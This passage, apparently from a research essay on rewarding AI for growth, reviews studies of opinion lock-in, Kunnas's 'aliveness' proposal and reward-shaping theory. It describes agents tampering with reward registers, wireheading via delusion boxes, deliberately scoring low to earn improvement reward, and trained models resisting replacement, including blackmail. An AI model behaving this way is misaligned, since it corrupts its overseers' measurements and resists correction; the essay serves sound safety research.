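(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only linearly. The group never corrects the errors in its early measurements and becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

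An AI that gives each of 100 people a weight of only 0.1 still gives them a combined weight of 10. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 among its users, lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without human help.

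They then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people revised their views according to how much they were told to trust the expert. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale.

It isn't surprising that the simulated people came to agree, since the same model played every part and they received no fresh evidence. Their move to an extreme is harder to explain, because simply averaging their views would have led to the middle. It might reflect the model's biases.

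The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a tree of ever broader clusters, and scored the diversity of users' messages from 0 to 1. The score depends on the size of the smallest cluster containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if that cluster always contains all million and 0.5 if it always contains a thousand.

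The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, their diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

The researchers also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version contributed. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the GPT-3.5 switches. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, version switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

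A new version differs from the old one in many ways, including its style and abilities, so a change in the trend doesn't show that recycled opinions were the cause. Messages also show what people ask a chatbot about, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity drops after a new version. They recommend randomised experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

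Even a clear loss of diversity wouldn't prove stagnation. When a society comes to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun, its views become less diverse but its knowledge grows. A society could also keep a wide range of opinions for centuries and learn nothing. The study therefore supports the fear mainly by describing a plausible mechanism, and gives little evidence that stagnation has begun.

### Comfort and the Human Garden

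Qiu and colleagues worry about a loop that repeats people's opinions back to them. Elias Kunnas, who has written a long book on what sustains civilisations, objects to the preferences that AI learns in the first place. He sets out his case in an essay, *The Hospice AI Problem*, and a longer monograph, *AI Alignment via Physics*. It has four main steps:

1. People's present preferences favour comfort and safety.
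2. An AI that served those preferences perfectly would keep people as contented dependants.
3. Wireheading is the same retreat into a comfortable equilibrium.
4. AI should therefore serve "aliveness", which joins stability to growth.

Kunnas judges preferences by what people do. He expects most people to say they would reject a safe, comfortable life without agency or purpose, but he says they choose leisure over challenging work, pleasant stories over harsh truths, and spending over investment. He gives no surveys or behavioural data to support this, and the choices show less than he claims. If someone watches a film after a day's work, an AI would be wrong to infer that she wants a life without work.

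Kunnas fears the Human Garden, a society in which a superintelligent AI prevents all violence and adjusts people's brain chemistry to remove grief and anxiety. It replaces childbirth with artificial wombs, ends human driving, does all the work and screens out upsetting information. People are safe and entertained but have no real control over their lives. Designers could add a rule that protects human agency, but agency involves risk and struggle, and Kunnas thinks comfort and safety would take priority whenever they conflicted with it.

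If a powerful AI acted only on a strong preference for comfort, something like the Garden would be a natural result. But the people who rate chatbots judge individual replies, not whole ways of life. Developers also aim for more than comfort and safety. For example, GPT-5's training rewards helpful answers, and Anthropic's guidance for Claude treats too much caution as a real risk.

The comparison with wireheading is weaker. Kunnas describes a wireheading agent as one that abandons the outside world for a "sterile, internal equilibrium". That fits the rat at its pedal, but Michael Cohen expects an advanced agent that controls its reward to keep using energy to secure that control. The Garden also need not involve wireheading. If people really want comfort and the AI provides it, nobody has interfered with a measurement, as the AI would if it drugged people so that they reported being content.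 A remedy for the Garden therefore might not stop an agent from tampering with its reward.

### Rome and Song China

Kunnas supports his fear of comfort with two examples from history. In his account, Rome gave up martial virtue for bread, circuses and stability in the second century CE and collapsed 250 years later. Song China, the most technologically advanced society of the eleventh century, turned to Neo-Confucian caution and fell to Mongols who were still willing to take risks. *The Hospice AI Problem* cites no historians for either claim.

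The chronology causes difficulties. The western Roman Empire ended in the fifth century, but the eastern empire, which inherited the same institutions, lasted until 1453. The Song lost northern China in 1127 and held the south until 1279, after more than forty years of war with the Mongols. Neo-Confucian teaching became the official basis of the state examinations only in 1313, under Mongol rule. The Mongol dynasty lost China in 1368, less than ninety years after defeating the Song, so its willingness to take risks did not make it last.

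Two examples also can't separate the effects of comfort from those of plague, civil war and invasion. A fair test would define comfort in advance and include comfortable societies that lasted and hardy ones that fell. Kunnas's third example, the modern West, can't confirm the pattern because its supposed collapse hasn't happened.

He calls the drift towards comfort a physical law, arguing that comfort and safety take less immediate energy than growth. But a heated home, a car and a hospital use far more energy than the hardships they replace, so there is no physical reason to expect a society to drift towards comfort as the state that takes the least energy.

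### Aliveness as a goal

*AI Alignment via Physics* defines aliveness as the capacity to generate and sustain complexity, consciousness and creative possibility over very long periods. Kunnas divides it into four "virtues". Integrity means pursuing a picture of the world that is both true and meaningful. Fecundity means creating stable conditions in which new things can grow. Harmony means achieving a lot with as little control as possible. Synergy means cooperation that produces more than its members could separately.

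Fecundity combines stability and growth. Kunnas argues that a system will stagnate if it only preserves itself and exhaust its resources if it only transforms itself. The AI must satisfy all four virtues at once, without sacrificing one for another.

He says the virtues follow from thermodynamics, information theory and control theory, which would make them less arbitrary than human preferences. But he accepts that facts about physics can't establish what anyone ought to value, and he calls the choice of aliveness a wager. He describes his links between the virtues and known AI failures as conceptual analogies that still need testing.

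His account of stability is inconsistent too. The essay proposes systems in which flourishing is the only stable equilibrium, but the monograph describes the good path as unstable, with a stable disaster on either side.

An AI that served aliveness would protect humans only under certain conditions. Kunnas thinks it would have reason to keep them because they open up possibilities that a machine can't efficiently reproduce, and because people and AI could achieve more together than apart. If these claims were false and humanity was a net burden, nothing in his framework would override that finding. He considers this intellectual honesty, but it is a serious defect for anyone who wants AI to serve people, because people's survival would depend on how useful they were to the AI's goal.

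Kunnas also warns that a small mistake in specifying the goal could be catastrophic. An AI told to maximise Fecundity might fill the universe with barely conscious beings. Aliveness also has the same measurement problem as any other reward, because nobody can reliably measure Integrity or Harmony, and a capable AI would look for ways to score well without having the virtues.

### Many competing values

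*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) also starts from living systems but argues against maximising any single goal. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, but it gave them many mechanisms rather than one number to maximise. These mechanisms stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

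Pain, thirst, fear and curiosity each guide behaviour in their own circumstances, and they often conflict. A hungry person eats freely and later remembers that she wanted to lose weight. Heylighen considers these conflicts useful because the values limit one another. A value that was overridden can also take over when circumstances change, as fear does when an animal hears a twig crack.

A single maximised measure has no such checks. Heylighen's example is judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which encourages more but poorer papers. An AI that maximised one measure of growth would have a similar incentive to take shortcuts.

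But a single function can balance several values. Suppose an AI divides 10 units of effort between knowledge, k, and safety, s. If it maximises 1.01k + s, it puts all 10 units into knowledge because knowledge has a slightly higher weight. If it maximises √k + √s, it divides its effort equally, because each extra unit spent on either value adds less than the one before. Heylighen would reply that nobody can write a complete function of this kind, since people are unaware of most of their values and the list has no clear end.

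This also casts doubt on Kunnas's proposal. Kunnas would keep a balance by forbidding the AI to trade one virtue for another, but still wants it to maximise aliveness, and a list of four virtues could easily omit something important.

Heylighen goes further and dismisses the existential risk from AI. One of his reasons is that an AI devoted to a single goal would have to examine an impossible number of plans. Even a chess game with 30 moves to choose from at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. But chess programs, which pursue a single goal, beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of these.

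He also argues that language models have no evolved drive to survive or dominate. An AI can do harm without such a drive, as the OpenAI models did when they attacked outside computer systems. These problems don't affect his case for competing values, which rests on the danger of pushing any one measure to an extreme.

### Growth of what, and for whom?

Anyone who makes growth the goal has to decide what should grow. *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical views prioritize preventing extinction, but that the importance of preventing stagnation depends on what kind of development is desirable. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually mean development toward technological maturity. By that standard, a monastery that has kept the same way of life for centuries has stagnated, even if its members think they are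 living very well.

A total also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose an AI's reward is the total gain in ability across 100 people. If 10 people gain 20 points each and the other 90 lose 1 point each, the total rises by 110, and the AI gets a large reward even though most people became less able. Rewarding the median person's gain would prevent this, but the AI could then ignore heavy losses among a minority.

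People may also not want the proposed growth. Kunnas says that AI should serve "what survives" instead of what people want. Someone would then have to overrule those who prefer an easier life, and an AI powerful enough to impose comfort on them could force them to struggle just as easily.

### Growth without a limit

Kunnas describes an opposite failure to the Garden, the Uplifted Woodlice, in which a civilisation pursues only growth and efficiency and either discards humanity or transforms it beyond recognition. The risk arises because an agent that maximises growth has never done enough. It would nearly always benefit from more energy, material and computing power, including whatever people need to live.

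Growth can also endanger a civilisation's survival. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes Bostrom's argument that a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the benefits of new technology. If a civilisation's continued existence is worth 1,000 and an invention would add 5, a 1 per cent chance that the invention destroys the civilisation is an expected loss of 10.

An AI that maximised expected growth could accept far worse risks. Suppose it can repeatedly bet the whole civilisation, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling its size and a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. Each bet multiplies the expected size by 1.2, so the AI always accepts. After ten bets, the expected size is about 6.2 times the original, but the chance that the civilisation has survived is only 0.6 per cent.

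An AI that maximised the expected square root of size would refuse the first bet, because 0.6 × √2 is about 0.85, which is less than the 1 it already has. Making further growth count for less can therefore remove the motive for this gamble, though the AI would still have a motive to expand when expansion is safe for it but harmful to people.

### AIs that pursue their own excellence

Another possibility is that the AI pursues its own growth. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested language models trained to see themselves in this way. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles, and then trained models on the rewritten answers. They compared three sets of principles:

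- The *Virtuous* principles drew on Aristotle's ethics and encouraged the model to pursue excellence with autonomy, self-worth, honesty and justice.
- The *Subordinate* principles drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" and encouraged obedience to human authority.
- The *Generic* principles asked the model to be helpful and harmless.

The researchers asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, improving themselves and avoiding human oversight. At every level of training, models based on Mistral-7B gave risky answers most often when trained on the Virtuous principles and least often when trained on the Subordinate ones. When the researchers further trained a Generic model on the Virtuous principles, its answers became riskier.

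Models can endorse a statement without acting on it, so Del Pinal and colleagues also tested larger models as office assistants. In 240 scenarios, the assistant read staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or restrict its tools. Virtuous models acted against the decision significantly more often than Subordinate models.

Obedience also made the models easier to misuse. The Subordinate models were more willing than the Virtuous ones to help users with harmful requests, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. On these tests, the Virtuous models were about as safe as the Generic ones.

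The choice of measures probably makes the danger look greater than it is. The Virtuous principles praise autonomy and self-improvement, so when a model trained on them endorses statements about those traits, this is partly a sign that the training worked. The office scenarios counted both blackmail and asking managers to reconsider as acting against the managers' decision. The researchers note that they measured dispositions, not ultimate goals. A very powerful virtuous AI might let people flourish, but whether they did would no longer be entirely up to them.

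The experiment is therefore evidence against encouraging an AI to value its own development and independence. It provides much less evidence about rewarding an AI for growth in the people it serves, which is closer to the aim of proposals such as Positive Alignment. None of the models received a growth reward of either kind.

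## What changes when improvement is rewarded instead of a level

An agent with a level reward receives reward at every step for how much it has of some quantity, such as knowledge, while an agent with a growth reward receives it only when that quantity increases. In many settings, the two rewards rank every course of action in the same order, so the growth reward gives an agent no more reason to keep improving than the level reward does.

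### Adding up the improvements

Let L(t) be the level at step t, on a scale with a top and a bottom. The growth reward for that step is L(t+1) − L(t). If the level goes 2, 5, 4, 9, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5. They add up to 7, which is the last level minus the first. The same is true of any path, because the sum adds each level in between once and subtracts it once:

(L(1) − L(0)) + (L(2) − L(1)) + … + (L(T) − L(T−1)) = L(T) − L(0)

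Without discounting, only the final level matters. If L measured how well a group of people were living, a miserable year with a good last day would score as well as a good year.

With a discount factor γ and no final step, the levels in between count too. The sum adds L(t) with weight γ^(t−1) and subtracts it one step later with the slightly smaller weight γ^t. What remains is

growth return = (1 − γ) × [L(1) + γL(2) + γ²L(3) + …] − L(0)

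The expression in square brackets is the level return, which an agent receives when its reward after every action is the new level. The agent's actions don't affect the starting level L(0). The growth return is therefore the level return multiplied by one constant, minus another, and neither constant changes how policies rank.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and a starting level of 0, an agent that jumps to 10 and stays there has a growth return of 10 and a level return of 100. If it climbs by one point per step for ten steps and stays at 10, the returns are about 6.5 and 65. If it reaches 10 for a single step and then drops back to 0 permanently, the returns are 1 and 10.

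Metoyer proves the same identity with the signs reversed, since rewarding a fall in a homeostatic drive is the same as rewarding growth in the drive's negative. The proof also covers episodes that end. In these, the final level is not multiplied by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 it counts 99 times as much as the level one step earlier. In a short episode, a growth reward can therefore favour a late jump in the level that a level reward would not.

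A level reward doesn't encourage complacency, because an agent at level 5 that can reach 6 would gain an extra point at every later step. Level rewards and improvement rewards both give credit for achievement, which a safety-only objective does not, so either can prompt an idle agent to act.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a lasting one-point rise in the level L is worth 1 under the growth reward and 100 under the level reward. If trying to achieve that rise also carries an expected penalty of 2 for possible harm, an agent with the growth reward does nothing, while one with the level reward makes the attempt. Once L reaches its ceiling, the growth reward can only be zero or negative, so if doing nothing keeps L there, doing nothing is again the best policy.

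### When falls cost nothing

A designer might decide not to penalize drops in the level, perhaps because setbacks are a normal part of learning. An agent whose level goes 0, 5, 0, 5 then earns 10 instead of 5, and it can earn another 5 each time it drops back to 0 and climbs again.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to steer a bicycle. The agent was rewarded for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. If its distance varied between 20 and 30 metres and it earned 1 point for each metre it moved closer, every lap would earn 10 points. After four laps it would have 40, more than the 30 it could earn by riding straight to the goal. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, a lap would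 earn nothing.

Another remedy is to reward only new records. The path 0, 5, 0, 5 then earns 5, because the second climb only equals the old record. But the agent loses nothing if the level later falls, so the path 0, 5, 0, 0 earns as much as 0, 5, 5, 5.

An agent can also gain by starting low. If it could score 6 on its first test but deliberately scores 2, and later reaches 8, its reward for improvement is 6 instead of 2. Penalizing drops in score doesn't prevent this, because the first score is still subtracted from the total. Under a level reward, the agent would immediately lose 4 points by scoring low.

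Only some reward rules give an agent a reason to hold back later on. If the reward equals the size of the improvement and later rewards count for less, an agent that delays only gets its reward later. If each record brings a fixed bonus, the agent does best to beat its record by the smallest amount that counts, just as a pole vaulter paid per record would raise the bar a centimetre at a time.

### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

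Designers often reward progress to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives a bonus on top of its task reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains why this works. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel exactly. If the potentials are bounded and the task has no end, the bonuses from a given starting state s₀ always add up to −Φ(s₀). Individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its return by repeating the loop to collect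 bonuses. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the bonus also preserves the order of all the other policies.

*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse. If a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which every policy that is best with the bonus is not best without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the environment a designer has in mind.

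A growth reward looks almost the same as a shaping bonus, except that γ is missing in front of the new level. Splitting it in two shows the difference:

L(t+1) − L(t) = [γL(t+1) − L(t)] + (1 − γ)L(t+1)

The part in square brackets is a shaping bonus with L as the potential, so it adds no lasting motive. The rest is a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. Any lasting motive from a growth reward is therefore a motive to have a high level.

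A shaping bonus can still make a large difference while the agent is learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, the bonus has the same effect as starting with Φ(s) as the estimated value of each state, provided that the learner chooses actions by comparing their values. Experience then corrects these estimates. Good initial estimates speed up learning, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad ones can slow it without limit, even though the best policy stays the same.

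The bonuses cancel only if the designer handles the end of an episode properly. Suppose a bicycle crashes at a spot with a potential of 8 and the episode stops there. No later step takes the 8 away, so the agent gains by crashing near the goal. Designers usually solve this by giving every final state a potential of 0, which removes the 8 on the last move.

Changing how a test is scored causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent improves from 0 to 5 points while the test counts every point double, so it earns a reward of 10. If the designer then returns to single points and re-marks the old performance as 5, the agent loses only 5 when it falls back to 0, and it keeps a reward of 5 despite ending where it began. The program should instead subtract the 10 it recorded earlier. According to Bahrpeyma, a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko showed that the shaping guarantee still holds when the potential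 changes, if the program subtracts the same figure when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent entered.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea to potentials that depend on everything the agent has done so far, such as the number of different states it has visited. Like a record, this number never falls, and it has a ceiling if the world is finite. They prove that an agent trained with such a bonus will not settle on a policy that earns bonuses at the expense of the real reward, because eventually almost no bonus is left to collect. The count must carry over between episodes, or the agent could earn the same bonuses again in each one.

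### A register that rewards only increases

Suppose the cleaning robot's register now holds a rating of the robot's skill on a scale of 0 to 10, starting at 0. The robot also gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans, through a separate channel it can't reach. As before, it has 100 steps and the register is ten steps away.

Under a level reward, the robot receives the rating at every step. It can walk to the register, set it to 10, walk back and clean for the remaining 80 steps, which earns 900 from the register and 80 from the rooms. If it cleans from the start and never practices to improve its rating, it earns only 100. Under a growth reward, the register can add at most 10 in total, so the same plan earns at most 90 and the robot does better to keep cleaning.

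The motive to tamper is smaller but hasn't disappeared. If the register were three steps away, the robot would miss cleaning six rooms during the trip but gain 10 in reward, so it would go. A low cap also doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will follow the best plan, since Metoyer's agents failed at their tasks when they could exploit a capped reward.

Much of the improvement comes from the reward being smaller. The growth return is 1 − γ times the level return, minus a constant, so with γ = 0.99 a designer could get a similar result by dividing the level reward by 100. Either change also shrinks the reward for honest improvement, so if the register is the robot's only source of reward, its choice between practising and tampering may stay the same. For example, if practice raises the rating by 0.1 per step, tampering is worth about 9.0 and practice about 6.3 under the growth reward, compared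 with 538 and 268 under the level reward, so the robot tampers in both cases.

The robot's behavior after tampering depends on how the designer treats falls in the register's value. If the designer penalizes falls, the robot loses 10 in reward when someone resets the register to 0, so it has a reason to resist. If the designer does not penalize falls, the robot benefits from every reset, because it can then set the register to 10 again. If the designer rewards only new records, the robot has nothing further to gain or lose from the register.

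A growth reward caps what an agent can gain by falsifying the level only if the scale is bounded and the agent can't alter the rest of the calculation. If the scale has no top, the robot can add 10 to the register at every step and receive 900 over 90 steps, as it would under the level reward. On a bounded scale, it could receive the same total by changing the *previous* reading, which the program has to store in order to subtract it. If the current reading stays at 10 and the robot keeps setting the stored one to 0, it receives 10 at every step. An agent that can rewrite the reward function could also remove the cap.

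### Agents that judge by comparison

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they hoped for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these habits could help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q(s, a) is the value the agent has learned to expect from an action, and ρ is an aspiration level chosen by the designer. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. This isn't strictly a growth reward, because the agent compares r with an expectation or a standard instead of the previous level. But it has a similar appeal, because the agent gets less reward for staying in a situation it has grown used to.

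The agents learned by Q-learning to find food in a small grid of squares, where each step on the food earned 1. For each type of reward, Dubey and colleagues searched for the settings that collected the most food reward over the agent's lifetime. The averages were:

| Setting | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
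| Food sends the agent to a random square (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration helps by lowering the value the agent gives to familiar empty squares. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square brings −0.95, so the agent soon prefers squares it has never visited, which it still values at 0. Because the aspiration subtracts the same amount at every step, it doesn't change which policy earns the most over a lifetime of fixed length. The benefit comes from better exploration and not from a better goal. In a simpler test with ten options, a standard exploration method collected 4,876, while the best agent with an aspiration collected 4,796. Comparison may therefore help mainly when an agent's way of exploring is poor.

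The expectation term changes the goal. Once the estimates have settled, the learning rule gives the same preferences as ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). With γ = 0.99, setting w₂ to 0.1 lowers the discount factor to 0.9, and setting it to 1 lowers it to about 0.5. The agent abandons an old food site quickly after the food moves, but it also values distant rewards less.

A badly chosen aspiration can make the agent perform worse. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square brings a reward of 0.1, so the agent can earn reward by wandering and will probably never find the food, even though the reward was supposed to prevent such inaction. In a larger grid, where eating sent the agent back to the start, too high an aspiration made it delay eating. It valued the starting squares so little that it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Lowering the aspiration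 by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life improved its performance.

Dubey and colleagues also treat f as a rough measure of the agent's happiness. When the ten options kept changing in value, the most successful agent had an aspiration that rose at every step. It collected about 34,600, compared with 32,200 for an agent with the task reward alone, but its happiness by this measure kept falling. When the options were nearly equal, comparison made the agents less happy and no more successful. Nobody knows whether such an agent feels anything, but the result is a reason for caution about training people's assistants to keep raising their standards.

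The simulations did not test wireheading, because the agents couldn't alter their own happiness. An agent that could set its aspiration, ρ, could easily raise its happiness. By lowering ρ from 1 to −9, it would gain 10w₃ at every step without finding any more food. Any reward based on comparison gives an agent two numbers to tamper with, the measurement and the standard it is compared against.

### Growth as a means and as an end

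People often value growth for what it leads to, as when they study medicine to cure patients. Marklund and colleagues examine what happens when a reward treats such a means as an end. Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a true reward of 0, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward, M. The agent must pass through the preparatory state to reach the goal. It then returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again.

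Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The designer then mistakenly gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 because it is a sign of progress. Under the mistaken reward, a circuit earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can have the same effect if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

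The problem arises because the preparatory state is easy to stay in, while the goal is hard to reach again. Learning and practice are often preparatory states of this kind. For example, a medical researcher can read another paper every day but may find a cure only once in a career.

A shaping bonus avoids the trap because the agent would receive 5 on entering the preparatory state and lose 5 on leaving it. Staying would earn no further bonus, so the full circuit would again be the best plan. Rewarding a change is clearly better here than rewarding a level, provided the agent also receives the true reward for the goal.

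Designers who learn a reward from human choices may make the mistake without noticing. People who compare two short clips of an agent tend to prefer the more promising one, and a standard learning method can wrongly count that promise as reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI earns reward for each short success, and none after the patient is cured, it has a reason to keep asking for one minute.

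Rewarding only new records would stop this therapist from repeating the same minute, but a fixed bonus per record would encourage it to raise the record by one second at a time. Even rewarding the exact increase would make longer abstention the goal, when the goal should be a patient who no longer suffers from the compulsion.

A designer who values growth as a means can therefore use a shaping bonus, which leaves the final goal unchanged, along with any motive to wirehead that comes with it. If growth is an end, the usual growth reward turns it into a preference for high levels, and the result depends on what L measures. Some people value improvement itself, and would rather improve steadily for years than start at the highest level. An undiscounted growth reward can't express that preference, because its total depends only on the first and last levels. A designer could add the preference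 by rewarding each rise more than an equal fall is penalized, but then the agent could collect extra reward by falling and rising again, like the bicycle circling its goal.

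## Rewarding an agent for learning

The best theoretical support for growth rewards is a thought experiment about self-deception. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving four kinds of agent a device that controls what they observe. They argued that only the knowledge-seeking agent would have no lasting use for it.

### The delusion box

The device, called the delusion box, sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world with a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observation. The photograph over the cleaning robot's lens works the same way, except that the box covers all of the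 agent's senses.

The four agents plan in the same way and differ in what they value:

- The *reinforcement-learning* agent values its reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The *goal-seeking* agent earns 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
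- The *prediction-seeking* agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a series so simple that it never guesses wrong.
- The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can by some distant time. Observations it wrote itself rule out nothing about the world behind the box, so it won't use the box consistently.

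An agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. If the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box once it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist. The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes 20 steps in the world and faking it takes 5, faking it is the better plan whenever the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

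Goals other than knowledge can also make the box useless. The goal-seeking agent uses the box because its goal refers to observations, so basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposes, would remove the reason to use it. This requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as that it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

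Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent can already get the maximum reward from the box, so it only has to stop anything from changing its program. It behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, because it can't learn once something has replaced its program. But survival alone gives it no reward, so it has to keep investigating.

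These results are highly idealised, since the agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to suspect that there is a box. Ring and Orseau present most of the results as informal arguments, not proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only an agent that knows how the world works, though they expect one that is still learning to end up behaving similarly.

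The agent's desire for knowledge is also built into how it plans. A trained agent would instead receive a number measuring how much it had learned, and it could falsify that number like any other reward. The thought experiment therefore supports curiosity as a defence against false observations, but not against an agent that takes control of its reward signal.

### One bit, once

Later work defines knowledge by how uncertain the agent's beliefs are. If w(ν) is the probability the agent gives to hypothesis ν, the entropy of its beliefs is

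H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

and the information gain from an observation e is the fall in entropy that it causes:

IG(e) = H(w) − H(w | e)

The agent chooses the actions from which it expects the largest total gain.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs is 1 bit. Lifting the cup reduces this to 0, so the agent earns 1 bit, and looking again earns nothing. If the agent makes its camera show heads without lifting the cup, it will see heads whichever way the coin lies, so its beliefs don't change and it earns nothing. A stream of random pictures would also earn nothing, since the pictures are equally likely whichever side is up.

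If the agent gets a blurred view that is right 90 per cent of the time, it can expect to gain about 0.53 bits from the first look and 0.21 from the second. However often it looks, the expected total never exceeds the 1 bit it lacked at the start. Information gain therefore rewards growth in certainty, but only up to a ceiling.

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) had proposed the knowledge-seeking agent as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher. His early versions, like the agent with the delusion box, valued observations they considered improbable. This works in a world without randomness, where an agent is unsure of what it will see only because it doesn't know enough. But if the agent sees a fair coin toss at every step and earns −log₂ of each observation's probability, it receives 1 bit per toss forever and learns nothing.

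Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this problem by rewarding information gain instead. They showed that the resulting agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small versions of these agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, a square beside the starting point produced random observations. The two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-gain agent ignored it and explored the maze.

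Aslanides also ran each agent 50 times, for 200 steps, in a maze where one square dispensed reward at random three-quarters of the time. The average share of the maze that the agents visited depended on what they had left to learn:

| What the agent values | Every square is a separate unknown | Only the dispenser's position is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Improbable observations, bounded score | 86.9% | 66.2% |
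| Improbable observations, unbounded score | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In the right-hand column, the information-gain agent knew everything once it had found the dispenser. Every action was then worth 0, so it wandered at random. A purely curious agent has a reason to act only while it has something left to learn. The other two agents stayed at the dispenser because its irregular rewards kept surprising them.

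Another demonstration included a square that altered the agent's sensors to report a reward of about 10¹⁶ at every step. An ordinary reward-maximising agent went straight to the square as soon as it came within the agent's six-step planning range. Afterwards the agent had no incentive to do anything useful. Aslanides describes this test only for the reward-maximising agent, so it illustrates the first of Ring and Orseau's four cases but not the last.

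### The noisy television

Calculating exact information gain takes a lot of computation. In Aslanides's program, planning time could grow with the square of the number of hypotheses, and a robot with a camera would have far too many hypotheses for this method. Designers therefore reward signs of learning that are easier to compute.

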